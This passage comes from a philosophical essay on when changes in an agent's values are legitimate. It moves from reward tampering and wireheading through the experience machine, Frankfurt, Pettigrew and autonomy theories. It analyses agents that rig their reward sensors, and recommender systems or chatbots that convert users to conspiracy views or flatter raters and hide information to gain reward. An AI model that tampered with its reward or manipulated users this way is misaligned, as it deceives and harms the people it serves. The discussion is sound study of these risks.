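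An agent that treats its reward signal purely as evidence about what to value can still tamper with it. Suppose Everitt and Hutter's chess program doesn't know the rules, and has a credence of 0.5 that a certain position counts as a win. Its goal is to win by the true rules, which it learns from its reward. If its sensor works, reaching the position has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If it first rigs the sensor to output 1, it expects to see a 1, conclude that the position is a win, and value it at 1, so it prefers to rig the sensor.

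Everitt and Hutter prevent this by allowing an action only if the agent would then expect each reward with the same credence as it would from a working sensor. This rule forbids rigging the sensor, which would raise the agent's credence in a reward of 1 from 0.5 to 1. They compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether there is milk, though seeing some should. Looking while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes breaks the rule, because the result is certain in advance. The rule implies Armstrong's condition that an agent's average expected credence about the right values must not depend on what it does. The rule also requires someone to give the agent suitable initial credences about values, which is an unsolved problem. Everitt and Hutter analyse only an agent that acts once.

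Tampering can also leave part of the connection in place. The best strategy for Metoyer's agents was to reset their needs once or twice and still reach the goal. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, count virtual reality as a way for people to fool their own reward functions, but a player who takes off the headset after an hour knows she hasn't climbed a mountain. The argument applies fully only when the agent keeps relying on the corrupted signal to decide what to do.

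### When nothing has settled what the agent values

The argument assumes that there is already a fact about whether the agent values the signal or the thing it tracks. For some agents there may not be. Suppose engineers train a robot to carry diamonds to a goal area, and a counter rewards it for each one. While the counter is accurate, as it is throughout training, the robot makes the same choices whether it values diamonds or high readings, because Everitt and Hutter's two formulas agree about every action. If the robot later discovers that it can turn the counter by hand and does so, there may be no fact about whether it has abandoned its values or found an easier way to satisfy them.

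The engineers could look inside the robot to see whether it predicts diamonds or readings when it plans. If it used only one of the two formulas, this would show which one it values. But a trained network might use a mixture of both that worked equally well in training, and then looking inside would only confirm that its values were unsettled. The engineers' intention doesn't determine what the robot values either. They wanted diamonds, so turning the counter is a failure by their standards, but the argument was supposed to show that tampering is wrong by the robot's own standards.

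People can be in the same position. Suppose a carpenter has felt proud only when she has made something well, and someone offers her a drug that produces the pride without the work. She may have no ready answer to whether she wanted good furniture or the feeling. In that case, her decision doesn't reveal a preference she already had, and neither choice goes against one.

I think the argument gives the carpenter at most a reason to wait. She can still take the drug next year if she keeps making furniture, but once she takes it she will feel proud of whatever she decides, so she could no longer learn from her feelings that she was wrong. This reason is only as strong as her doubt about whether she cares only about the feeling. If she were almost sure that she did, she would lose a year of it by waiting. The argument shows that by taking the drug she would settle an open question in a way that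 prevents her from reopening it, but not that taking it would be illegitimate.

### The hedonist and the experience machine

If a hedonist cares only about her own pleasure and uses an electrode to produce it, she gets what she wants, so she isn't wireheading and the argument doesn't apply. She would be wireheading if she judged her life by a mood-tracking app and edited its records, because she would get a high evaluation without the pleasure. A hedonist who cares about everyone's pleasure has values that concern the world, and an electrode in her own brain would do little to fulfill them.

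In 1974, Robert Nozick gave a well-known reason to doubt that people ultimately care only about pleasure. If everyone did, the argument would apply to very few people. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone could float in a tank with electrodes in their brain and seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing that none of it was real. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. They also want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person. Everitt and Hutter compare the choice of whether to plug in to the difference between the two kinds of chess program, since an agent that maximises reward would enter the machine and one with values about the world would not.

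But people may refuse because they prefer the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had always lived in such a machine, and to choose whether to leave it. About half chose to stay when he told them nothing about their real lives, and a large majority stayed when he told them that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison. If people cared about reality above all, most should have left in both cases.

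These answers weaken Nozick's evidence but don't support hedonism. About half of the students who knew nothing about their real lives would have given up everything familiar to return to them, which a preference for the status quo can't explain. Those who would have stayed may have been thinking of friends and plans they didn't want to lose, rather than pleasure. The argument against wireheading applies to any agent that values contact with reality, such as the mother who wants her son to be safe, even if some people don't value it.

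### Arranging one's own evidence

One proposed remedy for wireheading is to reward an agent for what it believes about the world instead of what it observes. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a robot earns rewards for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, but it can also stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. If its reward depended on its beliefs, the pictures wouldn't help, because it would know it had put them there. The remedy works only if the reward function reads the robot's beliefs correctly and the robot's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. The robot must also have no reason to tamper with the way it forms beliefs.

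People do sometimes tamper with the way they form beliefs. Suppose a café owner has a credence of 0.5 that his café is good. If it is, 80 per cent of its reviews will be favourable, and if it isn't, 30 per cent will be. A favourable review picked at random should raise his credence to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

Now suppose he tells his staff to show him only favourable reviews, and they can always find one. He would see praise whether or not the café is good, so his credence should stay at 0.5. If he moves to 0.73 anyway, he has done to his beliefs what the self-driving car did to its GPS reading. He could also have predicted the rise before seeing any reviews, so the change violates the reflection principle.

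Controlling which evidence one sees can be legitimate. A teacher who hides the names on exam papers before marking them removes an influence that might distort her judgement. She doesn't know which students will benefit, whereas the café owner has chosen his conclusion in advance.

The owner's trick works only if he ignores or forgets the filter. If he forgets it, his later self may reason well and blamelessly from the reviews he remembers, as jurors may from perjured testimony. But the change is still illegitimate, because he set up the deception himself when he told his staff to filter the reviews.

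Some beliefs that people set out to acquire are harder to classify. William James described a climber who must leap across a gap and is more likely to succeed if he is confident. If his confidence raises his chance of success to 0.9, then a credence of 0.9 is accurate, however he came by it. His belief is still connected to the world, because holding it changes his chance of success to match.

Blaise Pascal advised unbelievers who wanted to believe in God to act like believers, taking holy water and having masses said, until they believed. If this routine would produce belief whether or not God exists, following it for that purpose is self-deception, and the confidence it produces is no evidence that God exists. But Pascal thought that the passions blocked belief and that the routine would weaken them. If he was right, the unbeliever is more like Daniel, who had to listen to jazz for weeks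 before he could hear what was in it. The unbeliever can't tell which description fits by seeing whether he comes to believe, since he expects to believe either way.

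## Endorsement before and after the change

Under an endorsement test, a change of values is legitimate if the agent approves of it. Endorsement here means approving of a change in what one cares about, whereas Demski's formula was about trusting the opinions of another person or a later self. Pascal's unbeliever may approve of his routine before he begins it, and if it works he will almost certainly approve of it afterwards.

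The test has to specify when the agent must approve of the change, because her earlier and later selves may disagree. Elsa didn't want a cult to make her love jazz, but now she is glad it did. The slave owner refused to read the testimony of people who had escaped slavery, but if he came across it anyway and it changed him, he would be glad too. Requiring the earlier self's approval, with or without the later self's, rules out both changes. Requiring only the later self's approval allows both. None of these tests distinguishes the testimony from the cult, so basing legitimacy on endorsement requires a more selective rule about which approval counts.

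### Desires about desires

We could count only approval that is the agent's own. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of what makes a desire someone's own in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which compares three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and wants to abstain, but he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that the force moving him isn't his own. The wanton addict has the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is happy to crave the drug. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, he would do whatever was necessary to get his craving back if it stopped moving him.

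Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for the wish that a particular desire should move one to act, and he thought that people act of their own free will when they act on the desire they want to act on. On this view, a treatment that removes cravings respects the unwilling addict, because he had already rejected the desire he loses, but forcing it on the willing addict would not respect him. The view also settles the case of the man who craves gambling and wishes he didn't. The present-values criterion gave no way to weigh his desires against each other, but on Frankfurt's view the wish to be rid of the craving counts as what he himself wants.

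Gary Watson asked in "Free Agency" (1975) why a second-order desire should represent a person's own view. It is just another desire, and a person might be as indifferent to it as the wanton addict is to his cravings. If it needs the approval of a third-order desire, that desire will need approval too, and so on without end. Frankfurt had written that a person can stop the series by committing himself decisively to one of his desires, but Watson thought this was arbitrary. He proposed that a person's own view is his judgement about what is worth doing, which is different from a desire of any order.

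Frankfurt replied in two later papers. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he compared a person evaluating her desires to someone checking a sum. She could go on checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), he added that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no inclination to change her condition. This satisfaction isn't a further desire or judgement, so it doesn't itself need approval.

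That ends the regress, but it makes the account less useful for judging changes of value. Elsa loves jazz, wants to love it and has no inclination to change. The cult could have produced her satisfaction along with her love of jazz, and it could have changed her judgements about what is worth doing, which Watson relied on. T. M. Scanlon notes that a desire may also be truly someone's own because of its role in their life and its relation to their other desires. Elsa's love of jazz might fail this test in her first week, but it would pass after ten years of concerts, jazz-loving friends and a job in a record shop. Frankfurt, who was mainly interested in when people are responsible for what they do, accepted that if someone identifies with a desire, it doesn't matter how she got it. That may be right about responsibility, since Elsa can answer for what she does now, but the cult may still have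 done something wrong.

### Changes that produce their own approval

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines when this works. One evening she had to choose between writing her paper and seeing a film, and realised that if she wrote, she would be glad the next day. That seems a good reason to write. But suppose a drug would lead her to make choices that seriously harmed her, and would also make her happy with those choices and glad she had taken it. She shouldn't take the drug, even though she can be sure she would later approve.

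The drugged self's gladness is unreasonable, so we might count only later approval that is reasonable and doesn't rest on misleading evidence. Harman states this rule as a reflection principle for desires. A person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate things.

Harman thinks that even reasonable, informed endorsement after a choice may not be a reason to make it. She describes a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a baby. The girl knows that having one now would make her education much harder and that she would be a better mother if she waited. She also knows that once the child existed, she would love him and wouldn't wish she had waited. That love would be neither unreasonable nor misinformed, but it gives her no reason to conceive now, because there is not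 yet a child for her to love.

According to Harman, the principle looks plausible because a similar principle for beliefs does. But the aim of belief is always truth, whereas what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves and what she has become, and those things change. She can reasonably be glad of an outcome while admitting that another would have been better.

If the girl waits, she will probably love the child she has later and be glad of that choice too. If the two approvals simply cancelled out, either choice would be fine, but Harman thinks that having a child at fourteen is not. Comparing how glad the girl would be in each case doesn't help either. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and can barely make ends meet, and a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary had the child, she would be intensely glad of it,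 because she would love the child and could not bear the thought of its not existing. If she didn't, she would be only mildly glad that she had been prudent.

Harman applies the same reasoning to a man thinking of joining the army reserves in peacetime. He enjoys challenging authority and doesn't mind being what others would call lazy. The army would make him tough and respectful of authority, and he would come to value those traits. According to Harman, the fact that he would later be glad he enlisted is not a good reason to enlist, though she admits that this is less obvious than in her other cases.

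These examples are about which choice to make, and a bad choice can lead to a legitimate change, such as a young mother's coming to love her child. But the examples do show that approval can come from an attachment that the change itself created, and such approval is little evidence of whether the change was good. Harman, by contrast, would be glad she spent the evening writing because it was the better way to spend it, which is also why she should do it.

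Approval is therefore better evidence when the person might not have given it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several weeks of attentive listening wins over 80 per cent of the people whose lives jazz would enrich and 20 per cent of the rest. If Daniel began with a credence of 0.5 that jazz would enrich his life, then on finding that he loves it he should move to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

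If the cult wins over 95 per cent of both groups, Elsa's love of jazz should leave her credence at 0.5, because she, like the drugged woman, would have approved in any case.

### The nobleman who binds his later self

If later approval is such weak evidence, perhaps the earlier self should decide. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* contains a case that seems to support this. Pettigrew retells it with a Russian count called Pyotr, a young socialist who will inherit vast estates when his father dies. Pyotr signs a document that will transfer the land to the peasants who farm it. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals as they grew older, so he arranges that only his wife, Anna, can cancel the document, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks Anna to cancel it.

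Parfit thinks that Anna should refuse. This is puzzling, because people can normally release others from promises made to them. Parfit's explanation is that the middle-aged count is, in an ethically important sense, no longer the person who received the promise. He therefore can't release Anna from it, just as a man can't release his father from a promise made to his mother.

Pyotr rejects his later self's point of view before he comes to hold it, which the girl in Harman's example could not do once she was holding her child. But our sympathy for him may depend on what he values. Suppose a young count despises the peasants and has seen other landowners grow generous with age. He makes his wife promise never to let him give any land away, and at fifty he begs her to let him do it. Few people would want her to refuse, even though the count tried to bind his older self just as Pyotr did. If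 we side with the younger man in one story and the older man in the other, we are probably judging their values rather than which self came first.

Parfit could reply that the promise gives the wife some reason to refuse in both stories, and that in the second the good of the peasants outweighs it. That seems right, but then the younger self has only a claim that other claims can outweigh, not the authority to decide which of his later changes are legitimate.

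Pyotr's story also leaves out why he changed. If he grew attached to luxury, his earlier self had reason to distrust the new view. If he spent twenty years learning that estates divided this way usually end up with moneylenders, his earlier self would have wanted to know that. Anna can't tell which happened from the fact that one self approves of the document and the other doesn't.

### Approving of what one cannot yet imagine

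An earlier self may also be unable to judge a change, even one she approves of, because she doesn't know what it would be like. L. A. Paul developed this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014), which begins with an invitation to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say it is wonderful and that no human can understand it. But they say this as vampires, and the person deciding can't imagine the life they describe. Paul thinks becoming a parent is similar. A person who has never had a child can't know what having one will be like, so she can't assign a value to it by imagining it. Having the child may also change what she values.

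One reply is that she can treat her future values like any other uncertainty. Suppose she thinks parenthood has a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 to her and a 0.3 chance of being worth −5. Its expected utility is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, which she can compare with the value of a life without children. Pettigrew defends a reply of this kind. Paul objects that someone who bases such a personal decision on statistics about other people is not choosing authentically. This is a reasonable worry about how to live, but many sensible decisions depend on other people's experience, including the decision to have a first operation.

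Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that pregnancy and parenthood are impossible to imagine beforehand. Even if they were, she adds, a woman could decide rationally whether to have a child by relying on what others tell her about the value of these experiences. She then considers the objection that parents are poor witnesses because their testimony reflects their gladness that their children exist. The woman could reduce the problem by asking about particular things, such as how often a parent sees her friends, since love for a child is less likely to distort those answers than a judgment about whether parenthood was worth it.

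Paul suggests that someone facing such a choice should ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become. She can answer that without knowing what she will discover. But this is far too weak a test of legitimacy. A curious person might want to find out what it is like to be a fanatic, and her curiosity wouldn't make a cult's methods acceptable.

Agnes Callard offers a different answer in *Aspiration* (2018). She argues that many of the most important changes take years, and that the person comes to understand what she is after as she works towards it. Callard's example is a student who takes a music appreciation class although she can't yet enjoy the music. She may promise herself chocolate for staying awake to the end of a symphony. Chocolate already appeals to her, but she is using it to reach a value that she knows she doesn't yet appreciate properly.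 Like Daniel's, her reasons are proleptic, meaning that her present self can respond to one side of them but only her later self will fully understand the other.

Endorsement therefore continues during the change, as well as before and after it. The student approves provisionally at the start and can revise her opinion at each step. If the music still bores her after a year, she can conclude that she was wrong about it, or that it isn't for her.

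A sceptic could object that we don't need a special kind of reason to explain what the music student does. She may simply want to be a cultured person and trust her teacher's opinion of the music. Callard thinks these ordinary motives leave something out. A student who only wanted to seem cultured could stop once she had learned what to say at concerts, whereas someone who aspires to love music would feel she had missed the point if she stopped there. The difference is real, but a sceptic can still describe it as one between two ordinary desires.

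A harder objection to answer is that someone who only partly grasps a value may not be able to tell whether there is a real value to grasp. A cult recruit can also believe that his understanding is poor and that more study will improve it. His teachers may encourage him to think so, and to treat every doubt as a sign that he hasn't studied enough. To him, his reasons look just like the music student's. Callard explains how it can be rational to pursue a value one doesn't yet hold, but her explanation doesn't distinguish a good teacher from a bad one.

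### Giving every self a share

If neither self is entitled to decide alone, perhaps both should have a say. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, published in 2019, Pettigrew treats a person as a kind of committee made up of her past, present and future selves. When she makes a decision, she acts for the whole committee. Write U_i(a) for the utility that her self at time i assigns to the outcome of option a, and α_i for the weight that self receives, where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. When she knows what each option will lead to, she should choose the option with the highest value of

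$$V(a) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(a)$$

If she is uncertain, she uses her present credences to calculate the expected value of this sum. Pettigrew sees no need to average the credences of different selves, because they all want the truth and so none can complain if she uses her best present estimate of it. They share no such goal for utilities, so a self whose utilities she ignored would have a complaint.

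Pettigrew discusses Aneri's choice between working in conservation and joining the police. Suppose she has one past, one present and one future self, and that only police training would change her values.

| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self | Equal weights | Future self weighted 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

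With equal weights she should join the police. If w is the weight of her future self, police work is worth 2(1 − w) + 18w = 2 + 16w, which exceeds conservation's value of 6 only when w is greater than 1/4. So with a weight of 0.2 she should choose conservation. Her decision therefore depends on w, which the theory does not yet determine.

Pettigrew denies that reason requires equal weights, though they may seem the fairest choice. He points out that the numbers in the table could also describe someone who lives in an oppressive society and can either campaign against the oppression or learn to approve of it. If learning to approve would make her contented enough, then under equal weights she should do that, even though she could have made the society better. Pettigrew finds this intolerable and calls the problem the Stoic objection, after the idea that people should adapt their wishes to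 the world when they can't change it to suit them.

Pettigrew therefore suggests that a person may give more weight to the selves she is more closely connected to. Selves can be connected by shared memories and beliefs, a connection that usually weakens over time, or by sacrifices one has made for another. He imagines Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music and recently lost all interest in it. She now wants to study physics and has a university place thanks to her earlier hard work. He thinks she may reasonably give some weight to the musician she used to be, just as a granddaughter may consider the wishes of a dead grandmother who gave up a great deal for her education.

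Similarity of values is the connection that matters most for Aneri. Pettigrew proposes that, other things being equal, a self should count for less the further its relevant values are from her present ones. This prevents a future self from determining the choice just by having extreme preferences. For example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects to want to leave the money to his children when he retires. The more strongly his future self objects, the further that self's values are from his present ones and the less it counts. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign.

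Weighting selves by similarity brings back some of the problems of judging a change by present values. The slave owner would give his reformed self little weight, because that self's values would be very different from his own. The selves may also disagree about the weights. Aneri's present self might give her future self a weight of 0.2, while the police officer she became might think 0.5 would have been fair. Averaging their opinions about the weights would require further weights, which resembles the regress Watson found in Frankfurt's account. Pettigrew largely leaves the choice of weights to the present self. He thinks reason places few constraints on it, and that those he does find are closer to moral requirements.

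The sum also assumes that every self's utilities are on the same scale, so a difference of 4 must mean as much to the future police officer as to the present Aneri. Briggs has argued that we can't make such comparisons even between selves of the same person, which would make the sum meaningless. Pettigrew disagrees and spends a chapter on how to make them.

Pettigrew meant the theory as a guide to rational choice, but he has also used it to judge what others may do to someone. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had worried that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. In his paper on nudging, Pettigrew tries to replace the test of later approval with his weighted average. This is an improvement, because the judgment no longer depends only on the values the person has after the nudge. But if two processes would leave someone with the same values and the same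 life, the formula gives her later self the same utilities in both cases. It can't distinguish Daniel's weeks of listening from Elsa's cult unless the way the change happened affects a utility or a weight.

### When an AI system can change its own judges

An AI system that learns from people's reactions faces the same choice between earlier and later selves, and it may be able to influence which self does the judging. The model that Carroll and colleagues use to study this works in steps. At step t the world is in a state s_t, the person is in a cognitive state θ_t, and the system takes an action a_t. A transition rule then gives the probability of each possible next state of both the world and the person:

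$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Since θ determines the person's reward function, an action can change the standard as well as the outcome. The designers have to decide whose reward function should score each step. Three of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, for an interaction lasting H steps, are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{initial reward:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \\
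\text{real-time reward:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \\
\text{final reward:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})
\end{aligned}$$

Under initial reward, the person's original self judges everything. Under final reward, the self at the end does. Under real-time reward, each self judges what happens while it exists.

In the example of Bob and the conspiracy material, the original Bob scores each showing at −100 and the converted Bob scores it at 100. One showing converts him. Suppose the interaction lasts three steps and the original Bob scores being left alone at 0.

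| Objective | Show the material every time | Never show it | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | leaves Bob alone |
| Real-time reward | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | converts him |
| Final reward | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | converts him |

Under real-time reward, the system accepts Bob's initial dislike because his later enjoyment outweighs it. With only one step it would leave him alone, and with two steps converting him and leaving him alone would score the same. Under final reward it would convert him even with one step, because only the converted Bob's evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to real-time reward, because people click according to what they want at that moment. They compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer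 after reading it. A chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering the rater or hiding information, which would help explain why some chatbots flatter their users.

Initial reward gives the answer most people want here, but only because Bob starts out uninterested in conspiracies. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy material. If he recovered by chance, it would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the system on his current preferences wouldn't necessarily help, since by then he would ask for more conspiracy material.

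Optimizing for initial reward also doesn't stop the system from changing people. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He hasn't pursued this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate it. His original values imply that the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

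Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that gives every possible self a veto. With V_θ(π) again standing for the expected total score of a policy π by the reward function R_θ, the system may follow π only if

$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\text{doing nothing}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. This protects Bob, because the original Bob vetoes every policy that might show him the conspiracy material, which leaves doing nothing as the only policy that passes. But the rule would also keep the testimony from the slave owner if his present self preferred never to see it. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings the rule would allow the system to do nothing.

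The other four objectives have similar problems. One scores each step by the values the person would probably have had without the system, but a system trained on it can still push Derek into poetry. Another maximises real-time reward but forbids any influence on how the person's values develop, so it rules out helpful influence too. A third looks only one step ahead, so the system may learn to show clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose later. The last treats one set of values as correct, so the designers must first know which set that is.

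Some of these failures might come from the model. Carroll and colleagues note that its reward functions, which score actions and outcomes, can't directly express a preference about moving from one reward function to another. The model therefore can't directly represent Bob's being willing to become suspicious of the government after reading court records, but not after watching a thousand videos that a system picked to keep him watching. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a preference of this kind, and so does anyone who cares about how they come to change their mind. Adding such preferences would let the system respect Bob's wishes about the process, but it would still have to decide whether to follow the wishes he has now or the ones he would have after the videos.

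## How the change came about

Bob could arrive at the same suspicions about the government through the court records or through the recommended videos. On historical accounts, one route can be legitimate and the other illegitimate even if Bob has no preference between them, because agents with identical values may differ in whether they acquired them acceptably. Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that several philosophers similarly think a person's autonomy depends on her past as well as her present state of mind, because her past must be free of certain kinds of manipulation.

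### Ann and Beth

The best-known example comes from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out which values drive Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it. On reflection, she approves of her new life as fully as Ann approves of hers.

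Frankfurt's account treats the two women alike, because both are satisfied with the desires that move them. Mele thinks they differ because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities to assess her values and to keep or abandon them. We can define a change of values as illegitimate if it bypasses those capacities. The definition has to cover lost values as well as new ones. Suppose the brainwashers had only erased everything Beth cared about more than philosophy. Her love of philosophy would then be entirely her own, but the dean would have wronged her just as much.

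Mele was mainly interested in whether people like Beth are autonomous and morally responsible. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, repeats a condition from his earlier work, on which an agent is not responsible for an action if four things are true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent, suddenly and radically changed her values so that the action attracts her.
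4. As a result, she either can't bring herself to do otherwise or could do so only because of values that the manipulators gave her.

Wenzel's *Manipulated Agents* describes another of Mele's examples, in which a kind woman, Sally, wakes up with the character of the vicious Chuck. Mele doesn't blame her for the terrible thing she does that day, though he would blame Chuck for doing the same thing in the same state of mind. Wenzel suggests that Frankfurt could agree by saying that Sally isn't herself that day and so doesn't really identify with her desires. But nothing in her present mind distinguishes her from Chuck, so this reply would make identification depend on history too.

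Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, disagrees with Mele about responsibility. He considers a version in which manipulators turn Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then maliciously injures someone, Talbert thinks the victim can reasonably blame her, because blame is a response to ill will, which she has. He may be right, but this doesn't make the change legitimate, since a person can be to blame for acting on values that others had no right to give her.

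### Influences that leave reflection intact

*Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) discusses two conditions that Gerald Dworkin proposed for autonomy. Authenticity requires that a person identify with her beliefs, desires and values after reflecting on them critically. Procedural independence requires that nothing has influenced her identification in a way that makes it "alien to the individual". Under these conditions, a new value is legitimate if the person identifies with it on reflection and the influences on her did not undermine that reflection. Dworkin set no limits on what she may value, and he allowed that an autonomous person could choose to live as a slave.

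Elsa fails the second condition if the cult's drugs and coercion impaired her thinking. Beth is harder to classify, because the brainwashers may have left her reasoning intact and changed only the values she reasons from. This arguably interferes with her reflection too, since a person can assess one value only by relying on others, but a good teacher also changes those values. Dworkin therefore needs a way to distinguish influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it, and the word "alien" doesn't provide one. Vice argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy.

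### Whether the person would have resisted

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the fact that nobody is self-made. Outside influences explain everyone's values, so he looks for a way to tell which influences leave a person's values her own. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. In simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if

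1. she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

By minimal rationality, Christman means roughly that her beliefs and desires contain no obvious contradictions.

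These conditions fit Beth's case well, since she would certainly have resisted if she had known what the dean was doing. They also give sensible results for advertising. A perfume advertisement may work by making viewers associate the scent with beautiful people. A viewer who knows this and doesn't mind acquires her taste for the perfume autonomously. A viewer who would be annoyed to discover it does not, so the same advertisement can be acceptable for one viewer and manipulative for another.

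The slave owner is a problem for Christman. Suppose he saw where the testimony was leading when he came across it and fought against it, but couldn't forget what he had read. He resisted the change while attending to it, so he fails the first condition, even though his change of heart is a clear example of moral learning. Christman could reply that the man's resistance involved self-deception, because he was looking for excuses to protect his wealth. But the third condition rules out self-deception only in someone who doesn't resist. To answer the objection, Christman would need to add that irrational resistance doesn't count either.

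Mele points out another gap. The third condition applies only to reflection on how the desire developed. Someone may have acquired a desire rationally ten years ago but be unable to think rationally about it now. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require present rationality as well.

The first condition also depends on what people would do if they understood how their values had formed, and few people understand this. Someone who loves jazz may not know whether she came to love it because of the music itself, her older brother or a wish to seem sophisticated. Christman later considered this problem in *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, noting that this view of autonomy appears to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

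### Responsiveness to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold an agent responsible for an action only if the mechanism behind it is moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism might be ordinary deliberation, for example, or a compulsion. To be moderately responsive, it must be one on which the agent recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in an intelligible pattern. There must also be at least one possible situation in which the same mechanism would lead her to act differently because she had sufficient reason to.

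We can adapt this to changes of value by asking whether the process would have gone differently if there had been good reasons against the new value. If Daniel had found nothing in jazz after weeks of listening, he would probably have given up. The cult would have made Elsa love jazz even if there were little in it to love, and the dean's brainwashers would have succeeded no matter how good Beth's reasons were for living as she did.

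But this requirement isn't enough when applied to Beth's later actions. After the brainwashing, she deliberates as well as Ann does, and she would leave her desk if a student needed help. Fischer and Ravizza therefore add that the mechanism must be the agent's own. An agent makes it her own by seeing herself as someone whose choices affect the world and as a fair target for reactions such as gratitude and resentment. She must also have based these beliefs appropriately on her evidence.

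Mele doubts that the origin of these beliefs matters so much. He imagines Phil, a kind man who thinks for philosophical reasons that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night surgeons secretly implant the opposite belief, and the next morning Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Few people would deny that he deserves credit for it. The example shows that people can still be responsible for some of what they do after an illegitimate change. The surgeons still acted wrongly, because Phil had no part in changing his mind.

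It is also unclear which reasons count. If only reasons the agent already recognises count, the slave owner's change looks unresponsive, because he began by giving no weight to the suffering of slaves. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) defends an account of autonomy as responsiveness to genuine reasons and values. This explains why the slave owner's change is legitimate, since the cruelty of slavery is a genuine reason and the testimony made him respond to it. But we would then have to know which reasons are genuine before we could judge the process, so legitimacy would no longer be independent of what the person ends up valuing.

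### The fox and the grapes

People also change their values when they can't have what they want. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster used the story to introduce adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available without the person noticing. He contrasted this process with character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her wants to fit her circumstances. He thought that adaptive preferences usually lead people to think less of what they can't have, while character planning usually leads them to think more of what they can.

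Elster distinguishes sour grapes from character planning mainly by whether the person intended the change. But someone can intentionally fool herself, for example by repeating every morning that the job she failed to get was dreadful. And a man who moves to a village for work may come to love it without planning to, which seems harmless. In 1992 Luc Bovens proposed asking instead whether the new preference fits the person's reasons. In sour grapes, someone's preference between two options changes but her view of what makes such options good does not, whereas a character planner changes both.

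Suppose a lawyer judges jobs by prestige, weighted 0.7, and free time, weighted 0.3. A city firm scores 9 for prestige and 2 for free time, and a local practice scores 3 and 8.

| Job | Prestige weighted 0.7 | Prestige weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| City firm | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Local practice | 4.5 | 6.5 |

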